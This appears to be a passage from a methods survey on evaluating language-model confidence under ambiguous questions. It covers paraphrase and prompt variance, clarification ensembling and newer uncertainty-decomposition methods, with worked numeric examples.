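An evaluator studying the effect of the request for confidence has to keep the answer the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored. If one prompt produces "Holloway" at 90% and another produces "Johansson" at 60%, the difference in confidence may come from the change in answer. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting an answer once and showing it to the model with each confidence prompt.

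The way the evaluator presents that answer also affects the model's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. So the evaluator needs to keep the presentation the same across prompts or vary it as a separate factor.

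### A crossed design

An evaluator can compare these influences with a crossed design, which combines every version of one factor with every version of the others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to analyse such a design with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variance in scores by source. In a study of confidence, the factors would be the question, its paraphrases, the confidence prompt and repeated samples. Each paraphrase belongs to a particular question, so only the confidence prompts can be the same for every question.

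Here is an invented example with two questions, two wordings of each, two confidence prompts and two repeats. The evaluator has fixed the answers as "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" and "Scarlett Johansson", and the numbers are confidence in percent:

| Question | Wording | Prompt asking for a number | Prompt asking for a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balfour's successor | A | 93, 87 | 89, 83 |
| Balfour's successor | B | 89, 83 | 85, 79 |
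| Snake in The Jungle Book | A | 73, 67 | 53, 47 |
| Snake in The Jungle Book | B | 61, 55 | 41, 35 |

The overall average is 70. The Balfour question averages 86 and the Jungle Book question 54, each 16 points from the overall average, so the variance between questions is 16², or 256. The two Balfour wordings average 88 and 84, each 2 points from their question's average, and the two Jungle Book wordings average 60 and 48, each 6 points away. The variance between wordings is the mean of 2² and 6², which is 20.

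The number prompt averages 76 and the phrase prompt 64. Each is 6 points from their mean, which gives a variance of 6², or 36. The gap between the prompts is 4 points for Balfour and 20 for The Jungle Book, compared with 12 overall. Each prompt's average for a question is therefore 4 points from the value we would get by adding the separate effects of question and prompt, which adds 4², or 16. Each repeat is 3 points from the average of its pair, which adds 3², or 9.

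| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 256 | 76.0% |
| Wording of the question | 20 | 5.9% |
| Confidence prompt | 36 | 10.7% |
| Confidence prompt acting differently on different questions | 16 | 4.7% |
| Repeated samples | 9 | 2.7% |

With real data, some of the difference between wordings would come from chance variation among the repeats. Kishore fits a mixed model, a standard statistical method that accounts for this.

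The split shows where to spend effort. Suppose the evaluator wants the model's average confidence on one question over all acceptable wordings and prompts. With P paraphrases, C confidence prompts and R repeats of each combination, the error variance is

20/P + (36 + 16)/C + 9/(P × C × R).

A single reading has an error variance of 81, or a typical error of 9 points. Repeating the same prompt ten times only reduces the typical error to 8.5 points. Ten readings spread over five paraphrases and two confidence prompts reduce it to 5.6 points.

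The largest share, 76%, is the part that generalizability theory treats as signal, and it includes the effect of ambiguity. The model's confidence in "Johansson" may be low because the question fits two films or because the model lacks information about the cast, and the table would be the same in either case. Similarly, the artificial graders in Kishore's simulated example all favour long responses, and none of the reliability checks reveals this shared bias. More paraphrases and prompts would make the Jungle Book figure more precise, but the evaluator has to add a narrowed version of the question to the design to explain it.

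The shares in a real study could be very different. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied a similar analysis to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But these results are for accuracy, and wording may affect confidence more. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out which factors matter before running a full design.

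### How many paraphrases are enough

The number of paraphrases needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to know about one question or a whole test set. If confidence varies roughly normally across n paraphrases, an estimate of the variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)). That is 100% with three paraphrases, 63% with six and 47% with ten. Reducing it to 20% takes about fifty, so an evaluator needs dozens of paraphrases to claim that one question is sensitive to wording.

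Across a whole test set, the errors average out. With three paraphrases of each of 200 questions, the relative error falls to about 7% if the questions are about equally sensitive, so three to five paraphrases per question should be enough for an overall figure. Errors from confidence prompts don't average out in this way, because every question shares the same prompts. In Kishore's simulation, which used four prompts on 120 responses, the estimated prompt variance was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings, which also seems a sensible minimum for confidence prompts.

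*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested each multiple-choice question in its original form and five paraphrases, and found that models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions on average. Adding paraphrases can only raise that percentage, so it means little without the number of paraphrases. The average rate at which two paraphrases of a question get different answers doesn't automatically rise as paraphrases are added.

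### Checking that the meaning is the same

All of this assumes that the paraphrases preserve the question's meaning, which a single word can change. In "Which actress voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", the word "actress" rules out Holloway. An evaluator who included this paraphrase would mistake the effect of narrowing the possible readings for sensitivity to wording. But paraphrases that are nearly identical, such as those that change only a comma, make a model look more stable than it is.

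Kishore advises having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data. For ambiguous questions, asking the experts "Do these mean the same?" is probably too vague. It would be better for each expert to list the readings of the original and of the paraphrase separately, and for the evaluator to keep the paraphrase only if the lists match. The evaluator shouldn't use the tested model's answers for this check, because discarding every paraphrase that changes the answer would remove the variation the study is supposed to measure.

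Experts can't check thousands of paraphrases, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to group answers by meaning. Two people checked a sample of 200 groupings, and one approved 97.5% of them and the other 96.5%. Judging paraphrases of ambiguous questions is harder, because the judge has to identify interpretations that nobody has stated.

Using the tested model as the judge makes this worse. A model that has information about only the 2016 film may treat the original question and the "actress" version as equivalent, since both lead it to Johansson. The same gap in knowledge would then cause it to approve the paraphrase and answer both versions identically, and the evaluator would conclude that the model's confidence is robust. If the model also generated the paraphrases, it may be biased towards its own writing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found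 such a bias for answers, though they didn't test paraphrases.

A different model is a better judge, but models trained on similar text can miss the same readings. So people should check a random sample of the paraphrases, including some the judge rejected, and the evaluator should report how often they disagreed with the judge.

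## Splitting a model's uncertainty into two parts

Paraphrases keep every reading of a question, so they can show how noisy a confidence measure is but not why the model is unsure. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used rewrites that each allow only one reading. This let them divide a model's uncertainty into a part due to ambiguity and a part due to ignorance. Later researchers have changed how the method finds readings or compares answers, or have tried to separate the two parts without rewrites.

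### Clarification ensembling

The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarified questions. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version adds that "this country" means the US, and others name other countries.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A language model groups the answers that mean the same.
4. The evaluator calculates the entropy of the answers to each clarified question, and the entropy of all the answers pooled together.

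The entropy of the pool is the sum of two terms:

H(pooled answers) = I(answer; clarified question) + average H(answers to one clarified question)

The last term is the average spread of answers once the reading is fixed, and Hou and colleagues treat it as an estimate of ignorance. The term before it, the mutual information, measures how much the answers differ between clarified questions, and they treat it as a measure of ambiguity. In an ensemble, the same quantity measures disagreement between models, but here a single model answers several clarified versions of the question.

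Suppose a question has two equally likely readings. The model answers each reading correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer that is the same for both readings.

| Answer | First reading | Second reading | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the first reading | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Right for the second reading | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Shared wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.949 |

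The total uncertainty is 0.949 nats. The ignorance term, which is the average uncertainty within a reading, is 0.325, and the ambiguity term is the remaining 0.624.

Two equally likely readings could contribute up to log 2, or 0.693, to the ambiguity term. The term reaches only 90% of that here because the wrong answer is the same under both readings, so it doesn't show which reading produced it. The term measures ambiguity only to the extent that different readings lead the model to different answers, so it would fall to 0.347 if the model were right only half the time, even though the question would be just as ambiguous.

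The method separates the two Jungle Book models that gave identical tallies, because it uses more than one answer distribution. When the question includes the date, the well-informed model always answers Holloway for 1967 and Johansson for 2016, so all 0.693 nats count as ambiguity. The guessing model still splits its answers evenly between the two names for both films, so all 0.693 nats count as ignorance.

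The split is accurate only if the clarifying model finds the question's different readings. If it writes only the first reading in the table, the pool contains 90% right answers and 10% wrong ones. The total uncertainty is then 0.325, all of it counts as ignorance, and the ambiguity term is zero. Hou and colleagues point out that a clear question also has an ambiguity term of zero, because there is nothing to clarify. An evaluator who sees a zero can't tell whether the question is clear or the clarifying model missed a reading.

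The ambiguity term also depends on how evenly the versions are split between the readings. If the clarifying model writes nine versions for the first reading and one for the second, the term is 0.293 instead of 0.624.

### How well the split works

Hou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 200 questions from AmbigQA and GPT-4 write the clarified versions. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a random ambiguous question a higher value than a random clear one, so chance is 0.5. The ambiguity term scored 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. Its score rose to 0.90 when they replaced GPT-4's clarified questions with ones written by AmbigQA's annotators. That score is an optimistic upper bound because the same annotators also labeled which questions were ambiguous, but it suggests that most of the errors came from poor clarified questions.

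If about half of the 200 questions were ambiguous, sampling error alone could move a score of 0.72 by about 0.07 in either direction.

The ambiguity term averaged 0.67 nats for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for clear ones, where it should have been close to zero. Some of the 0.28 may come from small samples. If a model guesses evenly among eight names however the question is clarified, its true ambiguity term is zero. But with five clarified questions and ten answers to each, the estimate averages about 0.35 because small sets of guesses differ by chance. An evaluator can estimate this effect by randomly shuffling the answers among the clarified questions many times and averaging the recalculated terms, then subtract that average from the original estimate.

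The total also differs from the uncertainty that the model shows on the original question. A model that always takes the Jungle Book question to be about the 2016 film has zero entropy on the original wording, but its pooled answers have an entropy of 0.693 if it knows both casts. On Natural Questions, the average entropy for wrongly answered questions was 0.56 with the original wording and 1.18 after pooling answers to rewritten questions. Pooling can be an advantage, since models often choose one reading and show no uncertainty, but the total then describes how the model behaves over readings that somebody else chose.

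The ignorance term has the weakest evidence because Hou and colleagues did not test it by itself in their main experiments. They used the total to predict errors and the ambiguity term to detect ambiguous questions. They also warn that the ignorance term differs from the traditional definition of epistemic uncertainty, and that it estimates ignorance only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. "Name one princess in Frozen" breaks that assumption because it has one reading but two correct answers, so an even split between Anna and Elsa would count as ignorance. The term also measures how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are wrong, so a model that repeats the same myth every time gets an ignorance term of zero.

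Randomness in the choice of words also affects the ignorance term. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats this randomness as a third source of uncertainty, separate from ambiguous input and gaps in knowledge. Hou and colleagues drew answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely. For one-token answers, a model that is right 90% of the time at temperature 1 would be right 98.8% of the time at 0.5. The ignorance term would fall from 0.325 to 0.066, although the model's knowledge would be unchanged. Evaluators should therefore compare ignorance terms only at the same temperature.

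### Comparing answers by degree, and locating the ambiguity

Grouping treats any two answers as either the same or different. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that this loses gradations, such as those between "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, keeps the clarified questions but converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then builds a table of the similarities between every pair of answers, divides the table by the number of answers, and calculates the entropy of its eigenvalues, which sum to 1 and replace the group shares.

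If the answers are split evenly between two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.693 for unrelated responses, 0.325 for a similarity of 0.8, and zero for identical responses. Lowering the entropy for similar responses makes sense for descriptions, but may work less well for dates. "4 November 2001" and "16 November 2001" answer different readings of the Harry Potter question from AmbigQA, yet their numerical representations are probably very similar.

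*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) estimates how much each phrase in a question contributes to its ambiguity. The method, ShaQ, uses a language model to mark the ambiguous phrases and write possible meanings for each. The model under test then answers the question under every combination of meanings. For example, "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" has two ambiguous phrases, and two meanings for each give four clarified questions.

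The effects of clarifying different phrases can overlap. Suppose that clarifying either of two phrases alone removes 0.5 nats of uncertainty, and clarifying both removes 0.6. If the evaluator measures each phrase's effect after the other is already clear, each gets 0.1, and the two add up to only 0.2. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, average each phrase's effect over the possible orders of clarification. Each phrase then gets (0.5 + 0.1)/2, or 0.3, and the two add up to the full 0.6.

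Both papers retested clarification ensembling on AmbigQA, using the same score as before:

| Answering model | Tested by | Clarification ensembling | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | Walha and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Walha and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | Lee, Yoon and Lee | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Lee, Yoon and Lee | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Lee, Yoon and Lee | 0.63 | 0.64 |
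| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lee, Yoon and Lee | 0.62 | 0.65 |

None of the retests reproduced the original 0.72, and newer answering models made little difference. Most of the gains from the new methods are small enough to be sampling error.

The new methods did much better on other kinds of data. On AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions that Hou and colleagues generated with ChatGPT, Spectral Uncertainty scored 0.86 for both models, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for clarification ensembling. The task in AmbiEnt is to judge whether one sentence follows from another when one of them may be ambiguous. ShaQ scored 0.72 to 0.78 there, compared with 0.51 to 0.55 for clarification ensembling.

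ShaQ's advantage must come from how it finds readings and groups answers, perhaps because looking for ambiguous phrases one at a time turns up more meanings. The Shapley values can't explain it, because ShaQ detects ambiguity with the sum of its phrase scores, which equals the mutual information that Hou and colleagues defined. AmbigQA is hard because many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. A model that uses only the question's wording may miss them.

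Lee, Yoon and Lee had a language model play the user and rewrite ambiguous questions. Telling the model which phrase was ambiguous helped a little. The rewrites lowered the average entropy from 0.375 to 0.337 when the model was given ShaQ's phrase scores, but raised it to 0.439 when the model was given a single score from clarification ensembling instead.

### Measuring the spread of readings directly

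All of these methods infer ambiguity from answers. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) instead estimates the spread of readings, which is the spread of P(reading | question) in Cole and colleagues' formula. Its method, Intent-Sim, simulates several conversations between a user and an assistant and calculates the entropy of the user's possible intentions. This entropy can be high even when every reading has the same answer. In that case the ambiguity is harmless, and an answer-based term would be zero.

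Zhang and Choi wanted to predict which inputs a model would handle better after a clarification. A clarification helps only if the input is ambiguous and the model can handle it correctly once it is clear. They tested question answering, translation and inference between sentences. Their method, Intent-Sim, made the best predictions in four of the six combinations of model and task. When a system could ask for clarification on only 10% of inputs, choosing them with Intent-Sim improved performance twice as much as choosing them at random.

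They also show how much the results depend on how the readings are weighted. With GPT-3, a clarifying question and its answer raised accuracy on AmbigQA from 22.7% to 40.8% when every listed reading counted equally. When they weighted the readings by what askers had probably meant, based on the answers in Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. Clarification ensembling also weights the readings, but implicitly, by the number of clarified questions for each one.

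The answering model must also be able to use the clarification. A clarifying exchange lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's accuracy on ambiguous translations from 50.0% to 40.9%, so clarified questions would be a poor way to measure ambiguity for that model and task.

In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) have the model clarify the question, then measure how far its entropy drops. If the model can supply a missing detail, its entropy should be lower for the more specific question. If its knowledge covers only one "national championship", the clarification adds nothing useful and entropy should hardly change. Kim and colleagues call the result "perceived ambiguity" and acknowledge that it depends on the model's knowledge. A small drop could therefore come from a clear question or from gaps in that knowledge.

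Their formula averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of the question, not over its answers. A longer question may have more predictable wording, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the original was ambiguous. Kim and colleagues used the drop to choose examples for training models to ask for clarification. Llama 2 7B was trained on 3,088 examples, half of them ambiguous questions chosen this way. It handled ambiguous questions in five other test sets better than the same model trained on all 10,036 labelled examples. The drop is evidently useful for choosing training data, but measuring ambiguity is more demanding.

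### Showing the model another answer

Some methods give the model one answer and check whether its next answer changes, instead of using clarified questions. Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed iterative prompting, which repeats a question with earlier answers in the prompt. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe the method as comparing how often pairs of answers actually occur to how often they would occur if the answers were independent.

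Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two names. If its second answer doesn't depend on its first, each of the four possible pairs has probability 0.25, and the mutual information between the answers is zero. If its second answer always repeats its first, two pairs have probability 0.5 each, and the mutual information is 0.693 nats. The method classes the first result as knowledge and the second as ignorance.

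This assumes that aleatoric uncertainty makes a model insensitive to context. That is reasonable for the Frozen question, because a model that has learned both princesses' names gets no new information from "Elsa" in its context. It is doubtful for the Jungle Book question, where an earlier answer is a clue to which film is meant. A model that has learned both casts could infer from "Sterling Holloway" that the question is about the 1967 film, and repeat the name. It would score 0.693, the same as a model that is guessing and copies any answer it is shown. A model that is confident in a myth would ignore the earlier answer, so it would wrongly appear well informed.

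Iterative prompting also does poorly on quiz questions. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used it to predict Qwen3-14B's errors on TriviaQA, it scored 0.20 on their scale from random (0) to perfect (1), compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison in *Experts Don't Cheat*, but train the model for it. Each training example has two independent answers to the same question, for instance from two human experts. The model learns to predict both, and can use the first answer when predicting the second. The paper calls this cheating, by analogy with a student who copies because they don't know the answer. If the model already predicts the true distribution of answers, using the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second.

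For an answer y, the measure is

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | the first answer was y) − p(y)].

Suppose a model gives a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads. If it has learned that the coin is fair, seeing one head doesn't change its prediction for the second toss, and V is zero. Now suppose half the coins land heads 80% of the time, the other half do so 20% of the time, and the model can't tell them apart. A head on the first toss makes the 80% type more likely and raises the prediction for the second toss to 0.68, so V is 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.09. The true probability is always 0.3 away from its mean of 0.5, so its variance is 0.3², which is also 0.09. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals this variance whenever a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated.

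For the Jungle Book question, the pairs would come from different people, who have different films in mind. A model could learn that an even split is correct and that one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's. The pairs provide evidence about which answers are acceptable, which a single answer distribution doesn't. They don't show whether the remaining spread comes from ambiguity or from a question like the Frozen one, but they isolate ignorance more directly than clarification ensembling does.

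The data for this method is hard to get. Most question sets have one answer per question, or a list that annotators compiled together, and neither provides pairs of independent answers. Johnson and colleagues found that the method outperformed existing ones on ambiguous images, artificial language and a navigation task, but these experiments don't establish how well it would work for a large chatbot answering factual questions.

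### Ambiguity in a model's activations

A linear probe can estimate a question's ambiguity before the model writes anything. *Mind the Ambiguity* tests one on clear questions from three medical test sets and on vague versions of them, which a language model wrote by leaving out details, using broader words or adding a mild contradiction. The researchers trained the probe on activations at the end of the prompt. Across four models and the three test sets, it distinguished vague questions from clear ones with scores of 0.89 to 1.00. Measures based on the models' outputs scored between 0.32 and 0.83.

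The probe may have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites. A language model wrote all the vague questions from the same instructions, including those in the test set that the researchers kept out of training. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise a similar concern about an earlier study that compared original questions with clarified versions. On AmbigQA, where people typed both the ambiguous and the clear questions, their own classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's activations scored only 0.71 and 0.73. (A contradiction also isn't ambiguity in the usual sense, because it doesn't give a question two readings.)

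Replacing probe-flagged questions with their clear originals raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. But every question in that experiment was vague, so the result doesn't reflect the drawbacks of asking patients to clarify questions that were already clear.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for directions in activation space that track ambiguity. They calculated the average difference in activations between ambiguous sentences from AmbiEnt and rewrites that resolve the ambiguity. Adding this difference to a model's activations made the model more inclined to call a sentence ambiguous, and subtracting it made the model less inclined to do so. The effect was stronger on ambiguous sentences than on their clear versions, though the researchers describe it as weak.

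A shift in judgement isn't always an improvement. In one of the researchers' examples, the model correctly found no ambiguity in a multiple-choice question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. After they added the ambiguity direction, it described the wording as slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title.

They then trained models to answer questions while penalising changes in activations outside the ambiguity directions. For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, the calibration error fell from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127, and fine-tuning with random directions to 0.136, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Using the ambiguity directions lowered answer quality somewhat, with an average word-overlap score of 0.596, compared with 0.628 for ordinary fine-tuning.

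Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown these directions represent ambiguity itself, and they did not compare the directions with those for uncertainty or difficulty. Their method also produces a single better-calibrated confidence value rather than separate values for ambiguity and ignorance.

### Using ambiguity to predict errors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether knowing that a question is ambiguous makes ordinary confidence measures more useful. They started with a small neural network that uses up to six measures to predict whether an answer is wrong. They then trained one network for clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, and combined them:

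predicted error = (1 − a) × clear network + a × ambiguous network

Here a is either the question's ambiguity label, 0 or 1, or a probability from a separate ambiguity classifier. (In a second design, they kept one network and adjusted its prediction in proportion to a.)

The confidence measures were almost useless for detecting ambiguity on their own. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, all six scored 0.54 or 0.55, and counting the groups of answers did no better. Only the activations did better, at the 0.71 and 0.73 mentioned above. The full ambiguity classifier scored 0.72, so combining the features did not improve on the best single one. On TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the labels, even the activations scored only 0.54 and 0.56.

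Despite these weak classifiers, error prediction improved. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B with the two-network design, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect:

| Confidence measure | Test set | No ambiguity information | Classifier's probability | Ambiguity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
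| Iterative prompting | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| All six measures | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| All six measures | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The classifier's probabilities often improved error prediction more than the labels it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability contains more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but in the iterative prompting row, the label made the prediction slightly worse, while the classifier's probability nearly tripled the score. The classifier probably has inputs that the error predictor lacks, so its probability includes information about likely errors that has little to do with ambiguity.

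The gains are 0.02 or less in the rows with all six measures, which are a fairer test because the error predictor already has most of that information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings using the same questions on which they report the AmbigQA and TriviaQA results, and they accept that this may have inflated the scores.

The largest gain was on 100 yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, where ambiguity labels raised the score for all six measures from 0.499 to 0.967. The answer key accepts both "yes" and "no" for the ambiguous questions in this set, so one can tell from the label that the answer will count as correct, whether or not the model knew the evidence.

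### Cost, access and typical failures

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Walha and colleagues allowed up to ten clarified questions with ten answers each, so a test set of 1,000 questions could require 100,000 answers, ten times as many as they drew for semantic entropy. The computation ShaQ needs depends on the number of combinations of meanings, and three ambiguous phrases with three meanings each would give 27 clarified questions. A probe needs only one pass through the model. On the same graphics card, the probe in *Mind the Ambiguity* took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question, including the answer, while semantic entropy took 10 to 26 seconds.

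| Method | Work for each question | What the evaluator needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification ensembling | Up to 100 answers, plus grouping | Answers only | A missed reading makes the question look clear |
| Spectral Uncertainty | Up to 100 answers, plus similarities | Answers only | Missed readings; different answers with similar wording may count as nearly the same |
| ShaQ | Several answers to every combination of meanings | Answers only | Missed phrases or meanings |
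| Entropy over intentions | Several simulated conversations | A model that can simulate users | Harmless ambiguity raises the score |
| Drop after self-clarification | One rewrite and two entropy calculations | Token probabilities | An ignorant model sees no ambiguity |
| Iterative prompting | Several rounds of answers | Answers only | A clue to the reading looks like ignorance |
| Pair prediction | Two probability calculations per answer | A model trained on independent pairs of answers | Suitable training data are scarce |
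| Linear probe | One pass | Activations and labelled questions | The probe may learn the style of the labelled questions |

An evaluator who can use a model only through a commercial service usually can't use the probe or pair prediction, so clarification ensembling is the most direct choice. Its results depend more on the readings than on the formula. On AmbigQA, the annotators' rewrites raised the original method's score by 0.18, while the best of the newer methods gained about 0.06. If the test set is small, or the evaluator can narrow it to a few hundred suspect questions, having people list the readings is likely to help more than a more elaborate measure of entropy, provided their rewrites change only the reading.

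## What a clarified question takes for granted

Most papers that rely on clarified questions don't define them. Tang and colleagues propose a definition with three conditions. Uniqueness requires a clarified question to have exactly one right answer. Faithfulness requires that this answer also be a right answer to the original question. Answer equivalence means that two clarified questions with the same answer count as the same clarification.

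"Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film The Jungle Book?" meets the first two conditions. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer but isn't faithful, because Mowgli's voice actor didn't voice the snake. "Who voiced Kaa in Disney's 1967 film?" is worded differently from the first question but counts as the same clarification.

Tang and colleagues prove that the right answers to a question then correspond one to one with its groups of equivalent clarifications. Uniqueness and faithfulness ensure that each group leads to one right answer to the original question. Two groups can't lead to the same answer, because the equivalence condition would have merged them. They must also assume that each right answer has at least one clarified question that picks it out, since otherwise some right answers might have no group.

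The proof is short because the equivalence condition defines the groups by their answers. None of the conditions requires a clarification to be something the asker could have meant. "Who voiced Winnie the Pooh in Disney's 1966 film?" also has the single answer Sterling Holloway, so it meets all three conditions as a clarification of the snake question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but say it doesn't matter in practice because they write each clarification from the original question as well as the answer. Somebody still has to judge whether each rewrite is a plausible reading of the original question.

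### The same question for two models

Tang and colleagues' distinction between world ambiguity and model ambiguity can be stated as two counts. World ambiguity is the number of right answers to a question, and model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model gives with more than negligible probability. The Jungle Book question has a world ambiguity of two. Its model ambiguity is also two for a model that knows both casts, but one for a model that knows only the 2016 film.

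The well-informed model needs the user to specify which film they mean. The one-film model has only one candidate, and it couldn't answer even if the user replied "the 1967 one". In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) found large differences of this kind between models. They treated one listed reading of each AmbigQA question as the intended one and compared accuracy on the original and clarified wordings. Clarification raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%. They attribute Qwen3-8B's small gain to missing knowledge.

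Tang and colleagues define M by a model's answers to the original question but measure it with clarified questions. They ask each human-written clarification ten times and count its answer as reachable if at least nine replies match. If a model knows both casts but always assumes the 2016 film, M has one member under the definition but two under the measurement. The measured version is more useful to an evaluator because it separates what the model knows from how it tends to interpret questions.

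### CircleClar

Human-written clarifications are often unavailable, so Tang and colleagues also built a method, CircleClar, that estimates M from a model's replies alone. For factual questions it works like this:

1. The model lists, six times over, every answer that could be right on some reasonable reading.
2. A second model pools the lists and groups answers that mean the same.
3. For each candidate answer, the model under test writes a clarified question to which that candidate is the only answer.
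4. The model answers the clarified question ten times without seeing the candidate.
5. The method keeps the candidate if it is the most common reply and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

Suppose the lists contain Holloway, Johansson and a third actor. The model writes a question about the 1967 film and answers Holloway ten times, then writes one about the 2016 film and answers Johansson nine times. For the third actor it writes a question about "the television version", but no name appears more than four times in its answers. CircleClar keeps Holloway and Johansson. This takes 39 calls to the model, plus grouping and comparing the answers.

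Tang and colleagues tested four models on three data sets: 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, a hand-checked set of 100 called AmbigQA-HQ, and 96 ambiguous requests that a model had to turn into database queries. They used F1 to score how well each method's answers matched the reachable ones. CircleClar scored highest in seven of the twelve combinations of model and data set. On AmbigQA-HQ with GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 74.1, compared with 63.9 for an adapted version of clarification ensembling.

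With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, CircleClar lost on all three data sets, scoring 68.9 on AmbigQA-HQ against 77.9 for clarification ensembling. The comparison somewhat favours ensembling, because the researchers tuned its cut-off for each model and data set. But the result also fits how CircleClar works, since its consistency check removes bad candidates and larger models generate fewer of them. The check can't recover a reading that the lists missed, or detect a mistake when the model gives the same wrong name every time.

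The rule that Tang and colleagues propose is then to abstain if the estimated set is empty, answer if it has one member, and ask for clarification if it has more. Overall, CircleClar chose the right action more often than prompts that asked the model to choose directly, including one that spelled out this rule. It also beat a method from Baan and colleagues that shows a model several of its own answers before it decides.

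However, the actions counted as right came from applying the same rule to the reference sets. The experiment therefore shows that CircleClar predicts what the rule would recommend, but does not test whether the rule is a good one. A method can also recommend clarification after finding two wrong answers. When the researchers checked the answers as well as the action, CircleClar was generally strongest on AmbigQA-HQ, but the results on the larger AmbigQA set were mixed.

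### Can anyone list the readings?

The Jungle Book question seems to have few readings. Cole and colleagues give an example about two American football teams, "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" The answer depends on when somebody asks, so any date could define a reading. Kim and colleagues considered having a model present every valid answer to an ambiguous question, but rejected this as often unfeasible because there can be so many.

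People also disagree about which readings belong on the list. For "When did 'The Haves and the Have Nots' start?", AmbigQA listed a television series, a stage play and three individual episodes. Tang and colleagues kept only the series and the play in AmbigQA-HQ. They also left out "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which AmbigQA had separate readings for 2014, 2016 and 2017, because "latest" has one answer at any given time. That is sensible for a live chatbot, but if the answer key dates from 2017 and the model's training text from 2025, the latest version will be different in each.

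A model that lists a question's possible readings may include some that don't exist. Baan and colleagues found that models whose sampled answers named different actors sometimes invented film adaptations to explain the differences, which makes ignorance look like ambiguity. CircleClar will catch an invented film only if the model doesn't consistently name the same actor for it.

### Who decides what the asker meant?

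Kim and colleagues train models to ask for clarification on the assumption that users are best placed to say what they meant. That is hard to dispute in a live conversation, but the users behind a test set of old search queries can no longer be asked, and Baan and colleagues call their real intentions "impossible to reconstruct after the fact". AmbigQA instead uses the readings that annotators found on Wikipedia.

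An evaluator who treats one reading as the intended one is therefore making a choice that can change the results a lot. On the original AmbigQA wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59.1% of the time when Baan and colleagues chose one listed reading at random as the intended one, and 75.6% of the time when they accepted answers to any listed reading.

The asker may not have had either reading in mind. For example, someone who has heard of only one Jungle Book film isn't choosing between two films when they ask about it. There is also no official definition to settle which reading is right, as there can be for "furniture" in a government survey.

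### How likely is each reading?

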